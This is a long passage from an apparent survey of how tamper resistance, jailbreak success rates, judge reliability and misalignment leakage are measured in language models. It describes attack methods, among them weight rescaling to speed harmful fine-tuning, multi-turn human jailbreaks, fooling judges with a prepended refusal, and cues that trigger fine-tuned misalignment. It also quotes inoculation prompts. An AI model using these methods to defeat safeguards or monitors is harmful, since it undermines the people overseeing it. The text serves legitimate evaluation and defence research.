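The multiplication comes before the summing because an attacker needs a model that is harmful and capable at the same time, and a user needs one that is both safe and capable. Suppose a model has safety 0.9 and capability 0.1 for the first half of an attack, and the reverse for the second half. Both average 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25, which is too high for a model that was never both safe and capable. Multiplying at each checkpoint gives 0.09 throughout.

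The printed formula would give values in the hundreds for a 500-step attack, but the reported values run from 0.145 to 0.358, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently divided by the length of the attack. Even with this division, values are comparable only between attacks of the same length, because a longer attack gives the model more time in its broken state.

A low TRI is also hard to interpret, because a model that guesses at random does not score zero. If every question had four options, such a model would have safety of 0.75 and capability of 0.25, for a TRI of about 0.19. Llama 3.2 1B, which ranked tenth, scored almost the same (0.194). Phi-3-Mini ranked first with 0.358, although it has no tampering defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen synthetic training data may explain this. A model that never learned much hazardous biology would get a high safety score from the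 start, so the TRI measures the whole model and not what a defence added to it.

Small differences in the TRI mean very little. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that Llama 3 with latent adversarial training outperformed the undefended baseline, but the scores were 0.321 and 0.316. The baseline was also a different model, Llama 3.1, and its own score moved by 0.022 when only the attack's batch size (the number of examples per step) changed. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 0.05. But the top models stayed on top under all four attacks, so the large differences are probably real.

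Checkpoints should also be much closer together at the start of the attack than at the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue, correctly, that a defence that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. Che and colleagues undid most unlearning methods within 16 steps. A tester who measures only at steps 0 and 100 would miss how early such a collapse happened, and drawing a straight line between the two measurements would credit the defence with partial safety that it had already lost.

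### TAR in three studies

TAR, the defence that trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, is a good test of these scores because it resists fine-tuning unusually well but damages the model unusually badly. In TamperTest, its safety area was 0.917 and its capability area was 0.144. TamperTest reports its TRI as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Either value ranks it last of the 11 models, since the next lowest score is 0.194.

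A safety area of 0.917 means that TAR answered only about 8% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, while guessing would get 25%. A model that has merely forgotten biology should not do worse than guessing, so much of this score probably comes from answers that the scoring software could not read. The capability figure of 0.144 is also below guessing, presumably for the same reason.

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, reports that TAR gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses on MMLU-Pro, although the prompt asked for one. The undefended model always gave one. Before any attack, TAR scored about 0.18, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. When a language model graded the answers and accepted those in the wrong format, TAR's score rose only to 0.24, so formatting did not cause most of the gap.

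TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TAR therefore gives some protection, but a harmfulness score of 0.76 is still a failure. How much protection it appears to give depends on the judge and on how the attacks are combined. With a smaller judge model and scores averaged over the malicious attacks, TAR scored 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76, a gap about three times as large.

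Che and colleagues found the strongest resistance of all. Their best tampering attack raised TAR's accuracy on WMDP-Bio only from 0.28 to 0.36, the lowest final level of the eight unlearning methods they tested. But TAR scored only 0.12 out of 1 on MT-Bench, against 0.78 for the original model. They combine forgetting and lost ability in an unlearning score, computed before any attack:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W_{\text{rand}}}$$

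$M$ is the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one. $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, $W_{\text{rand}}$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $U$ is general ability, a weighted average of MT-Bench (half), MMLU (a quarter) and the exam questions in AGIEval (a quarter). Perfect unlearning scores 1 and the original model scores 0. TAR lost 0.42 in WMDP-Bio accuracy and 0.38 in general ability, so it scored (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or about 0.09. Representation rerouting, which fine-tuning undid easily, scored 0.96. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" because a model that can barely hold a conversation has little left for an attacker to recover.

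Ranking defences only by their final levels would have put TAR first in the study by Che and colleagues, while ranking them by the TRI would have put it last in TamperTest. The TRI is more accurate here, but it multiplies its factors into one number, so it does not show which factor failed. A harmful, capable model and a safe, useless one can get the same score. Testers who use the TRI should publish the safety and capability curves with it.

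### Time to failure

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) formalizes the time-to-failure score. The defender sets a threshold φ for the most harmfulness they will accept. A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness never exceeds φ, however long the attacker trains it, and weak resistance if its harmfulness exceeds φ only after more training steps than the attacker can run.

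The paper proposes setting φ at the harmfulness of the ordinary safety-trained model before any attack. In the invented example that is 0.15, so defence A would fail by step 200 and defence B would fail at step 0. Unlike the alignment drop, a time-to-failure score shows immediately when a defended model is too harmful before the attack begins. The paper also mentions a looser threshold, which requires only that the attacked model be less harmful than an undefended model after a successful attack. It accepts meeting this threshold as an early research goal on hard datasets, but not as a real defence.

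Most current defences can achieve weak resistance at best. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a defence called BECON and concludes that it "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", because harmfulness still rose when the attacker used a high learning rate or 20 passes through the data. For such a defence, time to failure is a better measure than the level of harmfulness at an arbitrary stopping point.

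The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the attacker's settings, such as the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained unlearned models on hazardous biology at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the attack on TAR ran for 510 steps and raised accuracy only from 29% to 31%. At a rate ten times higher, it reached 64% in about 66 steps.

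The 510 looks like the limit of the test rather than a time to failure, because several other methods also have exactly 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, with quite different final accuracies. It would be more accurately recorded as "more than 510". The smallest number of steps to failure at any learning rate is more useful, and by that measure TAR still lasted about three times as long as ELM, an unlearning method that failed in about 20 steps.

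Rosati and colleagues also explain how a defence can lengthen an attack without removing anything from the model. Gradient descent, the basic method of fine-tuning, becomes unstable if its steps are too large for the curvature of the loss, so a more sharply curved loss requires smaller steps, and more of them. In their worst-case formula, the number of steps grows with the square of the curvature. They built a defence that increases the curvature without changing the model's outputs. They also proved that an attacker who understands such a defence can undo it, though doing so increases the model's size proportionally.

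### Hitting time and what it can certify

The most careful definition of time to failure is in a later paper with the same first author, by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Their hitting time is the number of updates an attack needs to bring the model's loss on the harmful data down to a chosen level ε:

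$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}$$

Here θ is the released weights and θₜ the weights after $t$ updates. $\mathcal{A}$ is a full description of the attack, including the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), its step size and which weights it may change. The expectation averages over the attack's randomness, and the hitting time is infinite if the loss never gets that low. For a set of possible attacks, the hitting time is that of the fastest one. A certificate is a lower bound on this time that the developer can compute from the model before release.

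Removing information about a dangerous subject from a model's weights or outputs doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to teach it. Rosati and colleagues prove this using a model with a single weight, $a$, that predicts $aX$ when the right answer is $X$, which is either 1 or −1. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 for every input and its outputs contain no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at $a = 0$ is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 takes $a$ to 1 and makes every prediction correct. A certificate based on information alone therefore can't promise more than one step for every model.

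The argument behind this small example also applies to real language models. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, multiplies "query" numbers by "key" numbers to determine which earlier tokens to use. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product, and so every output, unchanged, but it changes the gradients and therefore the speed of an attack.

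Rosati and colleagues tested rescaling on the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, one pretrained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates, with three seeds. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the filtered model took 150. After rescaling, the filtered model took 125. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction slowed it to 225 updates, so it seemed more resistant than the filtered model, although rescaling had not changed its outputs.

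The paper's introduction goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that the tamper resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights were parameterised. The original gap was only 25 updates, each arm had three seeds, and the attack used plain gradient descent, whereas most attackers use optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. Rosati and colleagues say that other optimisers need their own analysis, and they later limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. Still, a tester who reports a hitting time should include rescaling among the attacks, because an attacker can do it in a single pass over the weights. On a small BERT model that had unlearned a task, rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, though with one seed.

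### Tokens to parity

All of these scores still require the tester to choose a threshold. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) avoids an arbitrary one by comparing each model with a model that learned the unwanted subject normally. The paper uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrains models of up to about a billion parameters. A filter removes the most medical fifth of the training data. The paper's new method, DETER, combines this filtering with one training step in every 50 that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. An attacker then fine-tunes each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicts such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data does. The score is the number of tokens this takes, divided by the number for a model with filtering alone.

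At the largest size, the DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens and the filtered model 0.10 million, a ratio of 20.36. RMU, applied to the filtered model after pretraining, reached only 1.47. DETER's ratio was 3.05 at the smallest size and rose at each larger one. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attacker's best learning rate and schedule for each model and averaged over three fine-tuning seeds, but used only one pretraining seed.

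The ratio shows that DETER is a much better obstacle than filtering alone, but not that it is a good one. Two million tokens is about 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the absolute budgets are small. Twenty times a tiny budget is still very small, so the ratio should always be reported with the number of tokens.

The same experiments give a reason not to substitute the loss at release for either figure. Glarou and Jaggi changed only whether pretraining and suppression shared the optimiser's running statistics. In their smallest model, sharing raised the medical loss at release from 0.47 above the unfiltered model's to 10.99 above it, so the model seemed to have far less medical knowledge. But with sharing, the attacker needed 1.62 times as many tokens as for filtering alone, compared with 1.66 times without sharing. Nearly all of the extra loss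 disappeared within the first few steps of the attack.

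## Measuring jailbreak susceptibility

Like a fine-tuning test, a jailbreak test compares the defended model with the same model without the defence, but it does not change the weights. The tester tries various attacks to get past the model's refusals and usually reports a single attack success rate (ASR). Two testers can get very different rates from the same model if they choose different attacks, allow different numbers of attempts or use different judges.

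### Setting up the test

The requests should differ from each other and cover several kinds of harm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 50 AdvBench prompts that earlier researchers had picked to avoid near-duplicates. With 50 prompts, the standard error is about seven percentage points if half the attacks succeed, so a ten-point gap between two defences could easily be chance. Zou and colleagues trained separate versions of circuit breaking on six categories of harm, and each version worked best on requests close to its own training data. A test set should therefore include kinds of harm that the defence's developer did not train on.

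It helps to also send the harmful requests without an attack. In tests by Zou and colleagues, an undefended Mistral-7B complied with 58% of these plain requests and an undefended Llama-3-8B with 12%. A defence can therefore look very effective on Mistral just by teaching it to refuse as often as Llama already does.

The attacks come in three broad kinds:

- Fixed prompts, or static attacks, are jailbreaks that someone wrote or generated before the test. Every model receives the same ones. They are cheap and repeatable, but they cannot react to the defence.
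- Automated search adjusts the prompt to the model under test. Some programs use the model's gradients, which requires the weights. Others have a second model read each reply and rewrite the request.
- Multi-turn red-teaming attacks the model over a whole conversation. The attacker may be a program, but the strongest published results on open defences come from experienced people.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *SoK* and found that most published attacks need only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. A provider that never releases its weights therefore still faces most of them.

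The tester also has to decide how many answers each attack may get from the model. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack got a single answer per request, another got up to nine and a third up to 25. The gradient search ran 250 optimisation steps before producing its one answer. The attacks used such different amounts of computation that their success rates are not directly comparable. A report should give the number of answers, the number of search steps and any calls to helper models.

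Finally, a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the tester also has to send harmless requests and count the refusals. Some of these requests should sound dangerous, because those are the ones a crude defence blocks. The harmless requests must also not have been used to train the defence. Zou and colleagues had used XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, in training, so they measured wrongful refusals on a different set.

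### What the success rate counts

Researchers use attack success rate (ASR) to mean a share of attempts, a share of requests, or the share of requests on which one particular jailbreak succeeds. In the formulas, $q_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ harmful requests, and $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to it on attempt $t$. The judge's verdict $J$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. $U$ is the set of jailbreaks tested, and $M(u(q_i))$ is the model's answer to $q_i$ with jailbreak $u$ applied.

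| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per attempt | $\frac{1}{nN}\sum_i \sum_{t \le N} J(q_i, y_{it})$ | How often does one try work? |
| Per request, with $N$ attempts | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{t \le N} J(q_i, y_{it})$ | For how many requests does a persistent attacker get an answer? |
| Universal | $\max_{u \in U} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(q_i, M(u(q_i)))$ | How many requests does the best single jailbreak unlock? |

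If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^N$. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Two defences that report 5% and 64% may therefore be equally good if the first was tested with one attempt and the second with 20.

Large attempt budgets also make real improvements look smaller. Suppose a better defence halves the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 2.5%. The per-request rate falls from 64% to 40% over 20 attempts, but only from 99% to 92% over 100. Both comparisons are valid, but they describe attackers with different budgets, and a curve of ASR against the number of attempts shows both.

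The formula assumes that every request is equally easy. If half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 5% per attempt, but only 44% of requests succeed within 20 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. The formula is a useful warning about retries, but testers should measure the success rate at each attempt budget rather than calculate it from a single try.

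Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, without using a jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges counted a success. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at their software's default randomness setting. The strictest of the judges they applied to these answers counted at least one success on half the requests. Some of those may be judge errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tries. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the next time.

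The attack budget can also reverse a ranking. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that hides it in nested fiction by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five answers per request, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the experiment does not show how much of the change came from the answer limit alone.

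The universal rate can be low when the per-request rate is high. If ten requests each yield to only one jailbreak, and it is a different one each time, the per-request rate is 100% but the best single jailbreak works on only 10% of the requests. The per-request rate is suited to measuring the risk from an attacker who has one question and will try many jailbreaks. The universal rate is a better guide to what happens after someone publishes a jailbreak for others to copy.

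### Why a useless answer should not count

The simplest judges check for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success. This is a poor test because a model can fail to refuse without giving the attacker any usable information. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable.

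The StrongREJECT score builds usefulness in:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A judge model first classifies the answer as a refusal (1) or not (0). It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the software rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer that is not a refusal scores the average of the two, so ratings of 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness give (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5. An answer rated 1 on both gets 0, the same as a refusal, whereas dividing the raw ratings by five would give it 0.2. The score does not measure correctness, so confident, detailed nonsense can still score well.

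The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how responses are scored. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into languages that are rare in training data and sent them to three models. Matching refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 responses as successes (96%), while a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted four (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

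Phrase matching also ranks jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues had people label 1,361 answers to 17 jailbreaks and compared several automated judges with the human labels. On a scale of 0 to 1, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). StrongREJECT scored answers 0.01 too high on average, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. Phrase matching would especially underrate circuit breaking, because models defended this way often produce gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase.

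Some researchers include the same requirement in their definition of success. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a successful jailbreak only if it both breaks the safety policy and does what the harmful request asked.

### Checking the judge

Better instructions do not guarantee a reliable judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four automated judges 596 answers from HarmBench that three people had each labelled. The judges were HarmBench's own trained classifier and three small open chat models, which Gao asked whether each answer complied with the harmful request. Precision is the share of the answers a judge calls harmful that are actually harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers it catches. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the ASR each judge would report for these answers.

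| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

Anyone who read only the last row would think the models behind these answers were very safe.

The recall of 0.06 does not apply to language-model judges in general. Gao used small models, did not tune the instructions and left the leading commercial models for later work. The answers also came from the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate their classifier, which may favour that classifier. Larger judges do better. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with expert labels on 92% of 100 answers, compared with 62% for phrase matching. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking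 Evaluators* (2026), judges that broke the decision into parts, as StrongREJECT does, agreed with people more closely than judges that gave a single verdict.

Even respectable judges can differ a lot when successful jailbreaks are rare. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) sampled 12 million answers from a small Qwen model and scored them with two judges. The HarmBench classifier classified 0.3% of the answers as unsafe, and a judge from the Granite family classified 4.4% as unsafe. If two teams tested rival defences, one with each judge, the disagreement between the judges could easily be larger than any real difference in the defences.

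Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This works well here for the HarmBench classifier, turning 53% into 44%, because the classifier misses almost no harmful answers. The method does not correct for low recall, and it is risky for a strong defence because precision depends on how common harmful answers are. Nearly half the answers in Gao's set were harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If that rate held for a defence that stopped every attack, the reported ASR would be 16% and the corrected figure 13%, although the true ASR would be zero. The real error would probably be smaller, since plain refusals are easier to recognise. Having people label a sample of the defended model's own answers, including some that the judge marked harmless, is safer.

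A defence can also change a judge's verdicts without making the model safer. Gao put a single refusal sentence in front of harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged, and left the answers unchanged. The three chat models used as judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the trained classifier reversed 0.4%. A defended model that apologised and then answered anyway could therefore look robust if a chat model judged it. However, a gradient search against the classifier's published weights changed its verdict on 21 of 30 harmful answers. For a similar reason, *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, forbids people who submit attacks or defences from using its judge during development.

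Several judges are harder to fool than one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies judged the answer harmful. The researchers had previously used three judges, but one of these confirmed 99% to 100% of answers, so a majority in effect needed only one of the other two. They kept each judge's verdict, which lets others apply a different rule later.

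### Circuit breakers under stronger attacks

Circuit breaking shows how much a defence's measured robustness can depend on the attacks used to test it. In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested circuit breaking on HarmBench requests with nine attacks and with no attack. Across these ten conditions, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. On Llama, the ASR of a gradient search fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. Conversation scores barely changed. Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other controls on the model's internal representations, had an average ASR of 0.8%.

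The defence raised the share of harmless requests that Llama refused from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues accounted for this when they compared circuit breaking with probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations and stop harmful answers. They set the probes' thresholds so that each defence wrongly refused about the same share of requests. On Llama, where that share was 6.2%, the better probe let through 6.8% of attacks on average and circuit breaking let through 3.1%. Without matched refusal rates, either defence could have looked better by refusing more requests.

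Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, retested one of the nine attacks. It searches over the numbers that represent the input inside the model instead of over words, so it requires the weights. Zou and colleagues had reported that its ASR was 15.7% on the defended Mistral and 9.6% on the defended Llama. Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimiser and the starting point of the search, and the rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then sampled 20 answers per request during the search, and both rates reached 100%. They had not tuned any settings.

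Schwinn and Geisler read 40 of the answers to check the judge and found that it had wrongly counted one success and missed three, so it was probably not inflating the result. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so it cannot distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistic for models whose weights are private. It is best used as a sanity check, because an attack this powerful ought to succeed, and when it appears to fail, the tester should suspect a problem with the attack.

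Ordinary conversation was a more serious problem. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn exchanges. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences through a chat window, with no access to the weights. The defences were circuit breaking, Cygnet, latent adversarial training and a refusal-training method called DeRTa. Each of 240 HarmBench requests went to up to three red-teamers in turn, who had 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and then a GPT-4o classifier checked the successes.

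On the three defences with open weights, people's success rate was 19 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 0% for every attack that used ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these two figures directly, because the attackers, budgets and scoring all differed. They could not run the automated attacks on Cygnet because its weights were private.

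About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, which suggests that the conversation mattered. But the red-teamers could use as many turns as they liked, and nobody tested how well the same people would do with only one, so the study cannot separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of human skill.

The ranking also changed, because red-teamers broke Cygnet more often than plain circuit breaking, although Cygnet had looked stronger under automated attack. Someone choosing by automated ASR alone would have picked the defence that did worse against people.

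Circuit breaking does give some protection against prompts, which recovered almost none of the knowledge that Che and colleagues had suppressed with it. But the 2024 results show that a low attack success rate under standard attacks was a poor guide to how well the method would resist stronger ones. The same gap between kinds of attack appears in much newer models. In an earlier version of the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, researchers sent both models jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed methods of disguising a request failed almost completely, and most of the successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's answers.

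### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both static and adaptive tests. The static test is a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the score is the share that the model refuses. The adaptive test uses automated attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. At a budget of $n$, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attacks, so its score at that budget is one minus the per-request ASR. A model that resists 95% of independent attempts would pass about 36% of the time at a budget of 20.

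OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons need some care. According to the system card, the static prompts came from attacker models instructed to get past GPT models, so earlier models were bound to do badly on them. A new model can do better on these prompts and still be vulnerable to many others. OpenAI reduced this problem by generating half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, and by using unfamiliar attackers in the adaptive test.

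Both of the system card's tests run without the filters that OpenAI puts around the model in its products. This is the right choice for measuring a defence built into the model, but it is less informative about what a customer could extract, since a real attacker has to get past the filters too. A report should state whether it tested the model with or without the filters, because the figures are not comparable.

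Anthropic has moved towards grading jailbreaks by severity. It published a draft severity scale after redeploying Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and says in the Fable 5.1 system card that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Severity grades are more informative than a percentage that counts a rude joke and a working cyberattack equally, but they depend more on the company's judgement. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Severity grades are easier to trust if outside testers can apply the same scale.

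The system card also reports that Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1 block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch. The company still expects them to block some, because it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity.

### Expert time as a measure

For the best-defended systems, evaluators often measure how much work an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all prohibited requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures this work in hours of expert effort. Its red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This accuracy requirement acts as a utility constraint, because it excludes jailbreaks that make the model's answers much less accurate.

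AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 systems, and the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. A success rate would make these systems look the same, but the expert time needed to jailbreak them distinguishes them. For two leading systems released six months apart, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Testers could use an already public vulnerability on the earlier system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one.

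The time also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), which describes AISI's work, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer who quotes only the biology figure is therefore reporting the best-defended subject. Across the models in one public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between general ability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

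AISI has continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. Digital Today reported that AISI needed about six hours to get past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model used tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Expert time has weaknesses as a measure for comparing defences. It usually comes from a single success by one team, and another team might have got lucky sooner. Attackers also learn from the first defence they attack, which puts the second at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would use several people of similar experience and vary the order in which they attack the defences. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, the next attacker needs almost no time. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically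 generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may soon be a poor guide to the effort an attack takes.

Measurements of jailbreak time should also include failed attempts. Li and colleagues reported the average time of successful attacks, which was 13.9 minutes for circuit breaking and 16.5 for Cygnet. This average makes Cygnet look more robust, even though people broke it more often, because it leaves out everyone who gave up after 30 minutes. Those attempts should be recorded as "more than 30 minutes", as with fine-tuning attacks that never succeed.

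Jailbreak susceptibility can also be measured in money, which allows human and automated attacks to be compared in the same unit. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That lower bound depends on the attacks FAR.AI ran, and a cheaper, untried attack would reduce it.

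## Measuring leakage

Researchers use "leakage" for three different things they measure: bad behaviour that appears outside the context that seemed to confine it, knowledge that survives unlearning, and harmful information that a series of answers reveals even though each answer looks safe.

### Behaviour that escapes its context

To find leaking behaviour, a tester asks the model the eight emergent-misalignment questions both unchanged and with a cue that resembles the fine-tuning data. The cue can be an output format, a topic or the system prompt used in training. A judge marks the misaligned answers in both sets, and the difference between the two rates shows how much misbehaviour the unchanged questions missed.

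Plain questions can miss nearly all of the leakage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations, with three seeds for each. On plain questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt told it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3% for the mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one with 90%. The prompt did not mention security or harm. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% and 43.3% on those two mixtures.

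A cue can also be a topic that any customer might bring up. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of the answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. These rates are lower than those for code, but ordinary users could trigger the behaviour without attacking the model. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA had not fallen either, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

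The evidence is weaker for models that receive good training after bad training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The coding prompt still produced about ten times as many misaligned answers as the plain questions, but the rate was only 0.41%, or about three answers in 800, so the later training had mostly worked on these questions. They also cite an Anthropic study in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. The cue there was the kind of work the model was doing, so rewording the chat questions would not have revealed it.

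Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad trait during training and drops the request afterwards, is especially likely to leave cues that trigger the trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. Reusing that prompt is a poor test by itself, because it openly asks for bad behaviour. But harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also brought out misaligned answers. They did not do this in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code, so the inoculated training must have caused the behaviour.

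In another experiment, the training data mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers. When the training prompt was restored, the rate was close to 100%, worse than the uninoculated model with the same prompt. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona.

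The results varied a lot between training runs. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the persona in none of the answers from some models and 90% of the answers from others. When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, only very similar wording triggered the persona. A leakage figure from one seed and one inoculation prompt is therefore weak evidence about the method.

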